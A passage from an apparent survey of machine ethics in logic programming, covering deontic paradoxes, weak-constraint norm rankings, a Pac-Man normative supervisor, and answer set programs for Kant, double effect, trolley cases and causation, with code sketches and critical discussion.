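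Some logicians tried to solve the problem with time. Jones ought to go and to tell until it is too late to go, and after that he ought not to tell. This works for Jones but not for obligations that hold at the same time. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. There ought to be no dog, and if there is no dog there ought to be no warning sign, but if there is a dog there ought to be a sign. While there is a dog, the owner is breaking the first rule and also ought to have a sign up. Another common response is a two-place operator, O(q/p), meaning that q is obligatory given p. There are now so many systems of deontic logic that Kowalski and Satoh quote a joke about there being at least one for every deontic logician.

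### Several consistent sets of obligations

In 1973 Bas van Fraassen proposed a way to reason from conflicting obligations without concluding that everything is obligatory. As Kowalski and Satoh present it, p is obligatory (written O p) if some consistent subset of what the obligations require logically implies p.

The woman is required to meet her friend and to rescue the man. She cannot do both, so the requirements are consistent separately but not together. The first implies that she ought to meet her friend and the second that she ought to rescue the man, so both obligations remain. No consistent subset of her requirements contains both, so the impossible obligation to do both never arises, and neither does the explosion. If she also ought to phone her mother, and can do so from the restaurant, it still follows that she ought to dine with her friend and phone her mother.

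In 1993 John Horty rebuilt this proposal in default logic, the system he later used for his theory of reasons. Each obligation becomes a default rule, and a conflict produces several consistent sets of conclusions. Something is obligatory under credulous reasoning if it is in at least one of these sets, and under sceptical reasoning only if it is in all of them. The woman therefore has both obligations under credulous reasoning, but under sceptical reasoning she is obliged only to do one or the other.

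Horty's version also lets one rule take priority over another, as the asparagus rule does over the rule about fingers. Kowalski and Satoh point out that logics with the two-place operator can handle this too, but that they also imply that one ought not to be served asparagus, which Horty's version does not imply.

Answer set programming produces several sets in much the same way:

```
meet :- promised, not rescue.
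rescue :- drowning, not meet.
promised.
drowning.
```

As in the example of the aunt and the neighbour, this program has two answer sets. In one she meets her friend for dinner, and in the other she rescues the man. If we delete the last line, only the answer set with the dinner remains. This program is better than the one about the doctor, which treated both norms as integrity constraints and had no answer set.

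Two answer sets may be the most anyone can offer Sartre's young man. The woman by the river needs more help, and a program can choose for her only if it can rank one answer set above the other.

### Obligations as goals

Kowalski and Satoh treat an obligation that someone might violate as a goal with a less desirable alternative, and do not use the operator O. Their approach develops an idea from Herbert Bohnert, who suggested in 1945 that the command "do a" is short for "either you will do a or else s", where s is something unpleasant. The agent must make every goal true, but some ways of doing so are better than others.

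Kowalski and Satoh write their goals in first-order logic. In the notation used so far, the woman's choice becomes:

```
meet :- not breaks_promise.
breaks_promise :- not meet.
rescue :- not man_dies.
man_dies :- not rescue.
:- meet, rescue.
```

The program has three answer sets. In the first, she dines and the man dies. In the second, she rescues him and breaks her promise. In the third, she breaks her promise and he dies anyway. The framework ranks these sets separately from the program, and Kowalski and Satoh do not prescribe how to specify the ranking. If a death is worse than a broken promise, the second set is best. They define an act as obligatory if it occurs in all the best sets, so she is obliged to rescue the man. Sartre's young man has two equally good sets, so he is obliged only to join or stay.

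They compare this separation with colouring a map. The rules require neighbouring countries to have different colours, while using as few colours as possible is a separate criterion. Someone in a hurry can stop at a correct map that uses one colour too many. Similarly, an agent with little time can act on a set that satisfies its goals, even if a better one exists.

For Chisholm's example, they give each obligation its own sanction. If Jones is free to go, then in the best set he goes and tells, and incurs no sanctions. Once he has stayed at home, he can no longer go, and in the best remaining set he doesn't tell and incurs only the sanction for not going. The obligation to tell no longer follows, so there is no contradiction.

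Oddly, the definition also makes staying at home obligatory, because Jones stays at home in every set that remains. Kowalski and Satoh reply to similar results that deontic logicians pay too much attention to what follows from the goals, when what matters is how to satisfy them. This is a reasonable answer for a program that has to choose an action, but a program that has to explain to Jones what he did wrong should use the sanction instead.

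Gupta and colleagues mention a standard objection to Alan Ross Anderson's earlier theory of this kind, which is that some obligations, such as being kind to strangers, carry no sanction. The objection has less force against Kowalski and Satoh, because their alternative could simply be that the stranger is hurt, rather than a punishment.

### Obligations as weak constraints

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, put the ranking inside the program. A weak constraint is written like an integrity constraint, but with a tilde and two numbers, which give the penalty for violating it and its level, in that order. The solver keeps the answer sets with the lowest total penalty at the highest level, then compares those at the next level down, and so on.

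All their encodings share a common core. In outline, and leaving out the matching rules for prohibitions, it looks like this:

```
obliged(X) :- act(X), not -obliged(X).
-obliged(X) :- act(X), not obliged(X).
does(X) :- act(X), not -does(X).
-does(X) :- act(X), not does(X).
:- obliged(X), -does(X).
:~ obliged(X). [1:1]
```

The first four rules let the solver guess, for each act, whether it is obligatory and whether the agent does it. The integrity constraint removes any set in which the agent fails to do something obligatory. The weak constraint, at the lowest level, discourages obligations that nothing calls for. The programmer then adds the norms of the case:

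```
act(meet).
act(rescue).
:- does(meet), does(rescue).
:~ -obliged(meet). [1:2]
:~ -obliged(rescue). [5:2]
```

Making the dinner obligatory incurs a penalty of 5 at level 2 for leaving out the rescue. Making the rescue obligatory incurs a penalty of 1, and making neither obligatory incurs a penalty of 6. The program cannot make both obligatory, because she would then have to do both, which is impossible. In the best answer set, she therefore rescues the man.

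In that set, meeting the friend is no longer obligatory, whereas on van Fraassen's credulous reading it still is. The only trace of the promise is the penalty of 1, so a program built this way would have to infer from the penalty that she owes her friend an apology.

Penalties are useful for distinguishing exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations, which are easy to confuse. Hatschka and colleagues take an example from Prakken and Sergot about the rules for a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, and if there is one it must be white, but a cottage by the sea may have a fence. In outline:

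```
:~ -forbidden(fence), not by_sea. [1:2]
:~ does(fence), -obliged(white), not by_sea. [1:2]
```

An inland owner who has put up a fence incurs a penalty for violating the first constraint, but can avoid a second penalty by painting the fence white. An owner by the sea incurs no penalty at this level, whatever the fence's colour. If a programmer had instead written "a white fence is allowed" as an exception, the inland owner with a white fence would also incur no penalty, and the program would no longer record that the fence shouldn't be there.

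### Constraints that switch off

Gupta and colleagues avoid penalties altogether. They translate "p is obligatory" into an integrity constraint that rules out every answer set without p, and they add a condition under which the constraint no longer applies. The woman's case could look like this:

```
:- promised, not meet, not rescue.
:- drowning, not rescue.
:- meet, rescue.
```

If the solver can freely assume which acts she performs, the first constraint requires her to keep her promise unless she is carrying out a rescue. The second has no exception, so she must rescue the man if he is drowning. The programmer expresses the ranking by choosing which constraint has an exception. For Sartre's young man, Gupta and colleagues let each obligation disable the other, which gives two answer sets.

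Their version of Chisholm's example is very short. Using the simpler of the two forms they describe:

```
:- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

The last line states that Jones doesn't go. This switches off the first constraint, and the third then requires that he doesn't tell. The second constraint has no effect because he isn't going, so the contradiction does not arise.

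Gupta and colleagues consider earlier solutions needlessly complex, given how easily people cope with such cases. Their own solution is simpler, but it achieves this by dropping an obligation as soon as someone violates it. Without the last line, the program accepts two sets, one in which Jones goes and tells and one in which he does neither. It doesn't rank the first above the second, so a program choosing Jones's actions might keep him at home. The same method gives alarming results in an example by James Forrester, in which nobody should kill, but anyone who does kill should do it gently. The constraints allow Smith either not to kill or to kill gently.

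The method works better when something other than the violation itself cancels the obligation. In another example, a man has borrowed a friend's car and must return it, if possible by noon and with the battery as full as before. He no longer has to return it if it is wrecked, and the deadline no longer applies if he falls ill. In one run, he falls ill at eight and returns the car at two in the afternoon with the battery almost unchanged. The program accepts this and reports that he failed to return the car by noon, with his illness as the reason.

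### Six promises against one rescue

The penalties of 1 and 5 gave the right answer for one promise and one rescue. Suppose the woman has made separate promises to several friends who are all waiting at the restaurant. If each broken promise costs 1, the totals at level 2 are:

| Promises | Penalty for rescuing the man | Penalty for keeping the promises | What the program chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
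| 1 | 1 | 5 | Rescue |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | A tie at this level |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | Dinner |

The program's solution is to let the man drown when six friends are at the table and to rescue him when there are five. It selects the rescue only because the weak constraint at level 1 ranks one obligation above five, which is unrelated to the value of a life.

A programmer could raise the penalty for abandoning the man to 1,000, but then 1,001 promises would outweigh him. Moving the rescue to a higher level removes the threshold altogether:

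```
:~ -obliged(meet). [1:2]
:~ -obliged(rescue). [1:3]
```

The solver now optimizes level 3 before level 2, so no number of promises can outweigh the rescue. This seems right when the promises are about dinner and the rescue is from drowning. It is less convincing if "rescue" covers getting a cat down from a roof and the six promises are to deliver insulin to diabetics. The programmer could put cats on a lower level and insulin on a higher one, but each change requires a moral judgment about which cases belong together. Ross would have objected to both schemes, since he refused to rank duties in general.

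According to Hatschka and colleagues, an obligation that is strictly more important than another goes on a higher level. If several lesser obligations can together match a greater one, they all go on the same level, with penalties that add up accordingly. For example, three obligations with penalty 1 would match one with penalty 3. A programmer can therefore write down either view about promises and rescues, but somebody has to choose the view first.

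The other two encodings require the same choice. Kowalski and Satoh's ranking could follow either view. In Gupta and colleagues' encoding, a rescue switches off every promise it conflicts with, however many there are, as if the rescue were on a higher level. A programmer who wanted several promises together to be able to outweigh a rescue would have to write extra rules to count them.

Levels can also introduce rankings that the programmer didn't choose. Hatschka and colleagues put every obligation that outranks nothing on level 2, set those aside, put every obligation that now outranks nothing on level 3, and so on. Suppose the programmer has decided only that rescues outrank promises and promises outrank answering letters, and has not compared honesty with anything. Letters and honesty both go on level 2, promises on level 3 and rescues on level 4. The program will lie to keep a promise,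 although the programmer never ranked promises above honesty. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes all obligations comparable and that some systems of norms may need answers that can't be compared. Kowalski and Satoh's ranking can leave two answers unranked.

### How law ranks its norms

Lawyers have three traditional rules for conflicts between laws. A higher law prevails over a lower one, such as a constitution over a statute. A later law prevails over an earlier one, and a more specific law over a more general one. The first usually takes precedence over the other two. A logic program can apply them directly:

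```
prevails(N, M) :- higher(N, M).
prevails(N, M) :- later(N, M), not higher(M, N).
prevails(N, M) :- more_specific(N, M), not higher(M, N).
```

The programmer can look up the rank and date of each law without judging its merits. Determining which law is more specific sometimes takes more work, but the wording is often enough.

These rules do not resolve every conflict. If a 1990 act lets guide dogs into restaurants and a 2010 act bans all animals from places that serve food, the program derives that each prevails over the other, because the ban is later and the guide dog rule is more specific. Courts often presume that a later general law leaves an earlier specific one in force, but they may find that the legislature meant to replace it. The rules also cannot settle a conflict between two sections of the same act when neither is more specific. Constitutions commonly protect both privacy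 and freedom of the press, with the same rank and often the same date, so a judge deciding whether a newspaper may print a politician's medical records must weigh one against the other.

The judge is then in much the same position as the woman by the river, except that a programmer can later encode the judge's answer.

Only the rule about specificity carries over easily to ethics, and it helps neither the woman nor the doctor. Ethical norms have no dates of enactment, and no constitution ranks them. Promises do have dates, but a later promise does not cancel an earlier one to somebody else, and if anything the earlier promise should take priority.

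### Norms for Pac-Man

Researchers have tested some of these methods on the video game Pac-Man, where they could choose and rank the norms themselves. Pac-Man moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding two ghosts, one blue and one orange. If he eats a large pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while, and he can eat them for extra points. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. A "vegetarian" one may eat the orange ghost, which counts as cheese, but not the blue one.

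In 2021 Emery Neufeld and colleagues added a "normative supervisor" to a program that had learned to play Pac-Man by trial and error. Before each move, the supervisor works out which moves comply with the norms, and the program chooses among those. If no move complies, it takes the least bad one. They wrote the norms in defeasible deontic logic, which combines operators for obligation and permission with defeasible rules. Hatschka and colleagues replaced this logic with their weak constraints and kept the rest of the software.

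They trained the player on 250 games and tested the supervisor on 1,000. The table also includes a third set of norms, "weak vegan", which they tested only with their own method:

| Norms | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Neufeld and colleagues | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 s |
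| Vegan | Hatschka and colleagues | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | Neufeld and colleagues | 94.0% | 1,414 | 0.010 | 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | Hatschka and colleagues | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 s |
| Weak vegan | Hatschka and colleagues | 89.9% | 1,204 | 0.002 | 0.043 | 6.7 s |

Both supervisors kept violations rare. With the vegan norms, Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games under the older supervisor and 31 under the newer one. The newer supervisor was also faster. The gap in games won with these norms was only about five in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

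With the vegetarian norms, Pac-Man ate the blue ghost about ten times under the older supervisor and once under the newer one, but he won fewer games under the newer one. Hatschka and colleagues think this is probably because their newer supervisor puts avoiding forbidden ghosts ahead of winning. They call their results ethically preferable, which depends on accepting that ranking. Someone who thought it worth eating nine more blue ghosts to win 34 more games would prefer the older supervisor.

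Some violations were unavoidable. Pac-Man and a ghost can reach a large pellet from different directions at the same moment, so he eats the pellet and then the ghost. Two scared ghosts can also trap him between them.

The weak vegan norms contain a small conflict. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost. He must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and after eating a ghost he must stand still for one move. If he stands still after eating the orange ghost, he might touch the blue one, so Hatschka and colleagues put the norm about the blue ghost on level 3 and the other two on level 2. Under these norms, Pac-Man ate more ghosts than under the vegan norms and far fewer than under the vegetarian ones. Nearly all the ghosts he ate were orange.

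The experiment is good evidence that a solver can apply a ranking of norms quickly enough to guide a player through a game. It could not test whether the ranking was right, because the researchers had made up the norms.

Even here, the norms took some work to specify. The program can only choose to move north, south, east or west, or to stop, so "do not eat the blue ghost" had to be written as a list of forbidden moves for each position in which a scared ghost was one or two steps away. Hatschka and colleagues found that even simple obligations could need many weak constraints. They expect an instruction such as "See to it that the child stays dry" to be harder, because the program would also have to foresee rain and keep the child indoors.

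## Moral doctrines programmed by hand, 2007 to 2022

The Pac-Man researchers could make up their own norms because nothing depended on whether the norms were right. Other researchers took theirs from moral philosophy. A philosopher's doctrine has no authority over people who reject it, but it is written down, so a programmer can translate it into a program and a reader can compare the two.

Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, started from an eighteenth-century dispute about lying. A friend is hiding in your house when a murderer comes to the door and asks where he is. Kant held that you must tell the truth even then. The French writer Benjamin Constant objected that morality contains many principles, and that you should apply whichever best fits the situation. Ganascia wrote one answer set program each for the doctrines of Kant, Constant and Aristotle,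 so that a solver could compute what each doctrine implies.

### Three programs about one lie

Ganascia reads Aristotle as telling people to choose the least unjust act available, and he takes this to be the act whose worst consequence is least bad. In outline:

```
act(A) :- option(A), not unjust(A).
unjust(A) :- worst(A, C), worst(B, D), worse(C, D), not just(A).
just(A) :- worst(A, C), worst(B, D), worse(D, C), not unjust(A).
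```

Here `worst(A, C)` means that C is the worst consequence of A. Further constraints force the agent to give exactly one answer. The worst consequence of telling the truth is the friend's murder, and the worst consequence of lying is the lie itself. If the programmer states only that lying and murder are both bad, the program treats each as worse than the other, and the agent tells the truth in half of the answer sets and lies in the other half. To get a verdict, the programmer must add that a lie is better than a murder. This eliminates every answer set in which the agent tells the truth, but Ganascia admits that no general principle justifies the addition.

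Kant's categorical imperative does without such rankings. It lets people act only on a rule, or "maxim", that everyone could adopt. Ganascia's program gives the agent's maxim to everybody and checks whether anyone is still trustworthy:

```
maxim(P, A) :- person(P), maxim(me, A).
untrustworthy(P) :- maxim(P, lie).
trustworthy(P) :- person(P), not untrustworthy(P).
ideal_world :- trustworthy(P).
:- not ideal_world.
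```

If the agent's maxim is to lie, everyone lies, nobody is trustworthy, and the last line eliminates the answer set. The agent can then only tell the truth, and the murderer finds the friend. The program can still represent individual liars. If only Peter lies to prevent murders, the agent stops trusting Peter but can trust other people.

The fourth rule in Ganascia's paper has a "not" in front of its condition, so a world counts as ideal when somebody cannot be trusted. Taken literally, the rules exclude honesty and recommend lying. This is probably a misprint, since Ganascia tested his programs with a solver and explains the rule correctly in words. A reader can catch it because Kant's opposition to lying is well known. The same mistake would be much harder to recognise in a rule that expressed only the programmer's own opinion.

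Kant's verdict also depends on how the programmer describes the act. Ganascia thinks Kant regarded speech as public, so this program records who tells a lie but not who hears it, and nobody can adopt the maxim of lying only to murderers. If the program recorded the listener, everyone could adopt that maxim and still trust one another the rest of the time.

Constant's theory needs the listener, because one of its principles is that you don't have to tell the truth to someone who doesn't deserve it:

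```
principle(tell(P, truth)) :- asks(P), not undeserving(P).
principle(tell(P, lie)) :- asks(P), undeserving(P).
undeserving(P) :-
    worst(tell(P, truth), C), worse(C, tell(P, lie)).
```

This program recommends only the lie. The murderer counts as undeserving of the truth because telling him the truth leads to something worse than lying to him. But by this definition the confused widow is undeserving too, if the programmer ranks her grief as worse than a lie. Most people who would lie to her would not call her undeserving. The program also relies on ranking consequences, which Kant's version avoided.

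### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect permits harm as a side effect but not as a means. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. In a version from 1949 by Mangan, which the philosopher Di Nucci quotes, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

1. The act itself is good or at least indifferent.
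2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Philosophers often test the doctrine on "trolley" cases, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track, and someone can save them at the cost of one life. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2009), in *Modelling morality with prospective logic*, wrote programs for six such cases. The legal scholar John Mikhail had reported how most people judge them:

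| Case | What would save the five | Most people's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Turning the trolley onto a side track, where it kills a man | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Pushing a heavy man into the trolley's path | Impermissible |
| Loop track | Turning the trolley onto a side track that loops back to the five, where a heavy man's body slows it | Impermissible |
| Man in front | Turning the trolley onto a side track where a heavy object slows it, with a man standing in front of the object | Permissible |
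| Drop man | Using a switch to drop a heavy man into the trolley's path | Impermissible |
| Collapse bridge | Using a switch to drop a footbridge into the trolley's path, with a man standing on it | Permissible |

The programs use abduction, a form of reasoning that starts from possible assumptions and works out which of them would give an acceptable result. The assumptions are the decisions open to the agent, such as watching or pushing. The program derives what would follow from each decision, and an integrity constraint rules out those that involve intentional killing. In outline, the footbridge looks like this:

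```
on_track(X) :- push(X).
stops_trolley(X) :- on_track(X), heavy(X).
intentional_killing :- human(X), stops_trolley(X).
:- intentional_killing.
```

A preference then selects the remaining decision with the fewest deaths. The agent by the switch diverts the trolley, and the agent on the footbridge does nothing. If there is also a heavy rock on the footbridge, the agent pushes the rock.

The preference did not work when Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a single program for two situations, one with a man on the bridge and one with a rock. Pushing the rock kills no one, so the usual preference would have discarded the answer in which the agent stands beside the man and watches, even though that agent had no rock to push. They replaced the preference with a special rule that discards only answers in which people die while a rock is available.

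The programs agreed with the majority in all six cases. This is weak evidence for the method, because Pereira and Saptawijaya had chosen the doctrine to fit those judgments and wrote a separate program for each case. The judgment about the loop track is also less settled than it appears in the table. In their later paper *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, they cite a study in which 56% of people thought diverting the trolley in that case was permissible, and they report that most moral philosophers agree.

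Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect to explain this more lenient view. It distinguishes acting in order to cause a harm from acting because the harm will occur. On the loop track, the agent diverts the trolley because it will hit the man, who is already standing there. If the loop were empty and the agent also pushed a man onto it, the agent would be acting in order to make the trolley hit him. In the program, switching from double to triple effect takes one line, which redefines intentional killing as placing someone in the trolley's path.

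Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object that such programs do no moral reasoning, because the programmer states which acts count as intentional killing. The objection is fair for the bystander case, where the program labels the man's death as unintentional. It is less fair for the footbridge case, where the program infers an intentional killing because a human stops the trolley. But that rule works only for trolleys, and a programmer would have to write a new one for bombs or medicines.

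### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Pereira and Saptawijaya later found a more general test for whether a harm is a means to a goal. Under this test, the harm is a means if the agent would not have achieved the goal without it. They apply the test to two pilots who want to end a war. One bombs a city to terrify the enemy into surrendering, and the other bombs a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die.

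```
war_ends :- enemy_terrified.
enemy_terrified :- civilians_die.
civilians_die :- bomb_city, not prevented.
```

```
war_ends :- target_destroyed.
target_destroyed :- bomb_target.
civilians_die :- bomb_target, not prevented.
```

Their procedure follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals. The program finds the decision that explains what actually happened, which in each case is the bombing. It keeps that decision fixed, adds `prevented` as a fact, and checks whether the war still ends. With the upper program it doesn't, so the deaths are a means and the bombing is impermissible. With the lower program the war still ends, so the deaths are a side effect. The test covers only the condition about means. A full check of the doctrine would also have to assess whether ending the war justifies so many deaths.

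The same test works for trolleys and bombs, which answers much of the objection from Berreby and colleagues. It still depends on the programmer's description of the causes. Suppose someone argues that the ruined buildings would terrify the enemy even if every civilian had escaped, and rewrites one line:

```
enemy_terrified :- city_in_ruins.
```

If the programmer adds another line in which the bombing ruins the city, the war ends whether or not anyone dies, and the program permits the bombing, even though the pilot, the plan and the number of dead are the same.

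The test also goes wrong when something else would have achieved the goal anyway. Pereira and Saptawijaya illustrate the problem with a forest fire. If lightning struck while somebody was having a barbecue in the dry forest, there would have been a fire even without the lightning. Similarly, if a blockade was about to force the enemy to surrender, the war would have ended without the civilian deaths. The test then classifies the deaths as a side effect, even though the pilot killed the civilians in order to end the war.

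Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted to show that logic programs can express different moral views, and they succeeded for the cases they chose. They say they are not defending either doctrine or trying to resolve the dilemmas.

### Four models in place of one

Berreby and colleagues wanted to move moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They divided it among four models. An action model computes what happens, a causal model traces what led to what, a model of the good classifies events as good or bad, and a model of the right determines which acts are permissible. The action and causal models contain no ethics, so a programmer can change the doctrine without changing them.

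The action model uses the event calculus, a way of representing in logic how events change the world over time. Facts that can change, such as where the trolley is, are called fluents. The main rules are, in outline:

```
holds(F, T+1) :- occurs(E, T), effect(E, F).
holds(F, T+1) :- holds(F, T), not ended(F, T).
occurs(E, T) :- automatic(E), not incomplete(E, T).
```

An event makes its effects true at the next moment. A fluent then stays true until some event ends it, so the programmer does not have to list everything an event leaves unchanged. Automatic events, such as a trolley hitting someone in its path, occur as soon as all their preconditions hold. They are "incomplete" while any precondition is missing.

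The causal model links these steps by treating each fluent as a consequence of the event that brought it about, and each event as a consequence of the fluents that had to hold for it to occur. The program can follow these links to connect an agent's act to an event several steps later.

### The footbridge under several doctrines

The test case in Berreby and colleagues' paper is medical, but their rules can also handle a trolley. For the footbridge, the programmer might describe the events like this:

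```
effect(push, man_on_track).
needs(kill(1), man_on_track).
effect(kill(1), trolley_stopped).
needs(escape(5), trolley_stopped).
```

The agent pushes the man at time 0, the trolley kills him at time 1, and the five people escape at time 2. The causal model derives that the push led to the death and the death led to the escape, and therefore that the push led to the escape.

The model of the good needs a standard, such as the right to life. Killing one person violates that right and counts as −1, while saving five people counts as +5. This assumes that every life has the same weight, which the programmer also has to state. Pushing the man therefore has a total weight of 4. Watching has no effects in this description, so its weight is 0.

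The programmer can now add several doctrines to the same description:

```
forbidden(utilitarian, A) :-
    weight(A, N), weight(B, M), N < M.
forbidden(no_killing, A) :- causes(A, kill(N)).
forbidden(double_effect, A) :-
    causes(A, E), causes(E, F), bad(E), good(F).
```

Act utilitarianism, which requires the act with the best overall consequences, forbids watching because pushing has greater weight. A code of conduct that prohibits killing forbids pushing and permits watching. The doctrine of double effect also forbids pushing, because the bad event leads to the good one. Its rules against acts that are bad in themselves and acts that do more harm than good do not apply here.

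If the agent instead diverts the trolley with a switch, the death and the escape lie on separate branches:

```
effect(divert, trolley_on_side_track).
needs(kill(1), trolley_on_side_track).
effect(divert, main_track_clear).
needs(escape(5), main_track_clear).
```

The death no longer leads to the escape, so double effect permits the act. The other two verdicts stay the same:

| Doctrine | Pushing the man | Diverting the trolley |
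|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible |
| No killing | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Double effect | Impermissible | Permissible |

The framework makes such comparisons much clearer than separate programs do, because all three doctrines use the same events and causes. If their results for an act differ, the difference must come from the doctrines themselves.

The programmer also makes some choices in describing the events that are easy to miss. The causal rules trace only things that happen, and a prevented death does not happen, so the programmer has to represent saving the five as a separate event. The programmer also decides whether watching causes anything. If watching has the effect that nothing blocks the trolley, and the five deaths need that effect, then watching has a weight of −5 and causes a killing. The ban on killing then forbids both watching and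 pushing. Double effect also forbids both, because watching now does more harm than good. The agent on the footbridge has no permissible option under either doctrine, although neither doctrine has changed.

### A doctor with three treatments

In Berreby and colleagues' own example, a doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments. With the treatment called Gamma, 30 of the patients who recover do so only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. The authors compare eight doctrines and two standards of good. One standard values helpfulness, so it counts each cure as good and each death as bad. The other is the right to life. The net weights in this table follow from their rules:

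| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Died | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Net weight, helpfulness | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Act utilitarianism | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Double effect | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Net weight, right to life | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Act utilitarianism | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
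| Double effect | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |

Double effect forbids Gamma under both standards because the deaths are a means to the cures. Act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha under the rights standard, even though Alpha kills more people than it cures. The rule for rights counts as good any event that involves people and does not violate the right, including the treatment's failure to help 65 patients. Few people who care about the right to life would choose Alpha for that reason. The rule is precise, but this consequence may be unintended, and running the program is a good way to discover it.

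Their version of Kant has a similar fault. They translate his principle that one must never treat people merely as means into a rule that forbids an act if any of its effects on people is not one of its aims. The rule forbids all three treatments, but it would also forbid diverting the trolley, even though the victim there is not a means to anything. It also permits a murder if the victim's death is the murderer's aim and the act affects nobody else. Berreby and colleagues call their rules only one of many possible translations. No authority can settle what Kant's principle requires, so a critic can show that a translation departs from his text but cannot get an official correction.

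A simpler mistake appears in the printed rules for double effect, which refer to the test of benefits against costs by a different name from the one used in its definition. A solver would not report an error. It would fail to prove the misnamed condition, and negation as failure would then permit Alpha under the helpfulness standard. The published verdict forbids Alpha under that standard, so the program that produced it presumably used the right name. Anyone can find this mistake, like Ganascia's extra "not", by comparing the rules with the doctrine.

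### When two causes are each enough

The causal model matters most when several agents act at once. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, argue that most earlier programs took one of two shortcuts. Some make the death an immediate effect of pulling the switch, which makes pulling it equivalent to shooting the man. Others compare the world before and after the act and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley arrives, these programs attribute that death to the agent at the switch.

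In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, two factories discharge waste into a lake that supplies a village with water. One makes loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicines. The village's treatment plant can clean the water only if pollution stays below a threshold, and either factory's discharge alone is enough to reach it. If both factories discharge at the same time, the village loses its water.

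Under the usual counterfactual test, neither the loudspeaker factory nor the medicine factory caused the harm, because the other's waste would have been enough on its own. A program that used this test to apply a norm against depriving people of water would find no violation.

To avoid this, Sarmiento and colleagues use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for such cases. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together are enough for the outcome but would not be enough without it. The loudspeaker waste and the plant's limited capacity form such a set, as do the medicine waste and the plant's limited capacity. Both factories therefore caused the shortage and violated the norm.

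If the loudspeaker factory discharges its waste a few hours before the medicine factory does, the village's water is already undrinkable when the second discharge begins. Sarmiento and colleagues then identify the loudspeaker factory as the cause. The simpler causal rules of Berreby and colleagues do not check whether the water was already undrinkable, so they would also count the medicine factory if the programmer had listed undrinkable water as an effect of each discharge.

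Sarmiento and colleagues translated their definition of causation into a logic program and proved that the program derives all and only the causal relations that the definition implies. No one has as strong a guarantee for the translation of Kant, but this proof covers only the step from the definition to the program. Whether the NESS test is the right account of causation remains disputed, and a programmer could still describe the lake incorrectly. Identifying the causes also doesn't settle which factory acted wrongly, because one makes medicines that patients need to survive, and the other, Sarmiento and colleagues add, might employ many of the villagers.

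### Choosing a doctrine for a new case

In Saptawijaya and Pereira's *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, a character in a story chooses the moral doctrine. A robot must rescue a princess from a castle by fighting either a giant spider or a human ninja. It assigns a value of 0.4 to surviving the spider and 0.7 to surviving the ninja. A "utilitarian" rule lets it fight only when the value is above 0.6, so it fights the ninja. The princess objects to killing humans, which leaves the robot with no permissible plan, and it gives up. She then imposes a "knight" rule that requires it to save her no matter what, so it fights the spider and dies.

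The program applies each rule correctly and can switch rules during the story, but it cannot determine whether the princess should have imposed the knight's rule. Similarly, the framework of Berreby and colleagues returns a verdict for each of eight doctrines without recommending one. A hospital that wanted a single answer about the three treatments would first have to choose a doctrine and a standard of good. Some researchers have tried to avoid part of this choice by having programs learn from cases that people have judged.

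Intentions are also a problem outside textbook cases, which state what the agent wants. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a trial in which nobody saw the man fall from the footbridge. The jury knows only that the accused was on the bridge, and it may hear evidence that he was running or that the bridge was slippery. Their program estimates the probability that he pushed the man intentionally and returns a guilty verdict if that probability is at least 0.95. The programmer has to supply the probabilities that link running or a slippery bridge to an intentional push, because the doctrine does not include them.

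Most of the published tests are thought experiments with few facts, certain outcomes and only two or three options. Sarmiento and colleagues contrast them with the decision whether to make a vaccine compulsory. At first this looks like a conflict between personal liberty and public safety. The problem changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. If the programmer had not thought to record ethnicity, the program would give the same verdict whether or not the allergies were concentrated in one group, whichever doctrine it used.

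## Learning unwritten norms from cases, codes and text, since 2003

A programmer who does not want to choose a moral doctrine can start from cases that people have already judged and look for the rules behind those judgments. Professional ethics is convenient for this because some professions have both a written code and a record of decisions about how it applies. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, analysed a large set of such cases and built SIROCCO, a program for engineering ethics.

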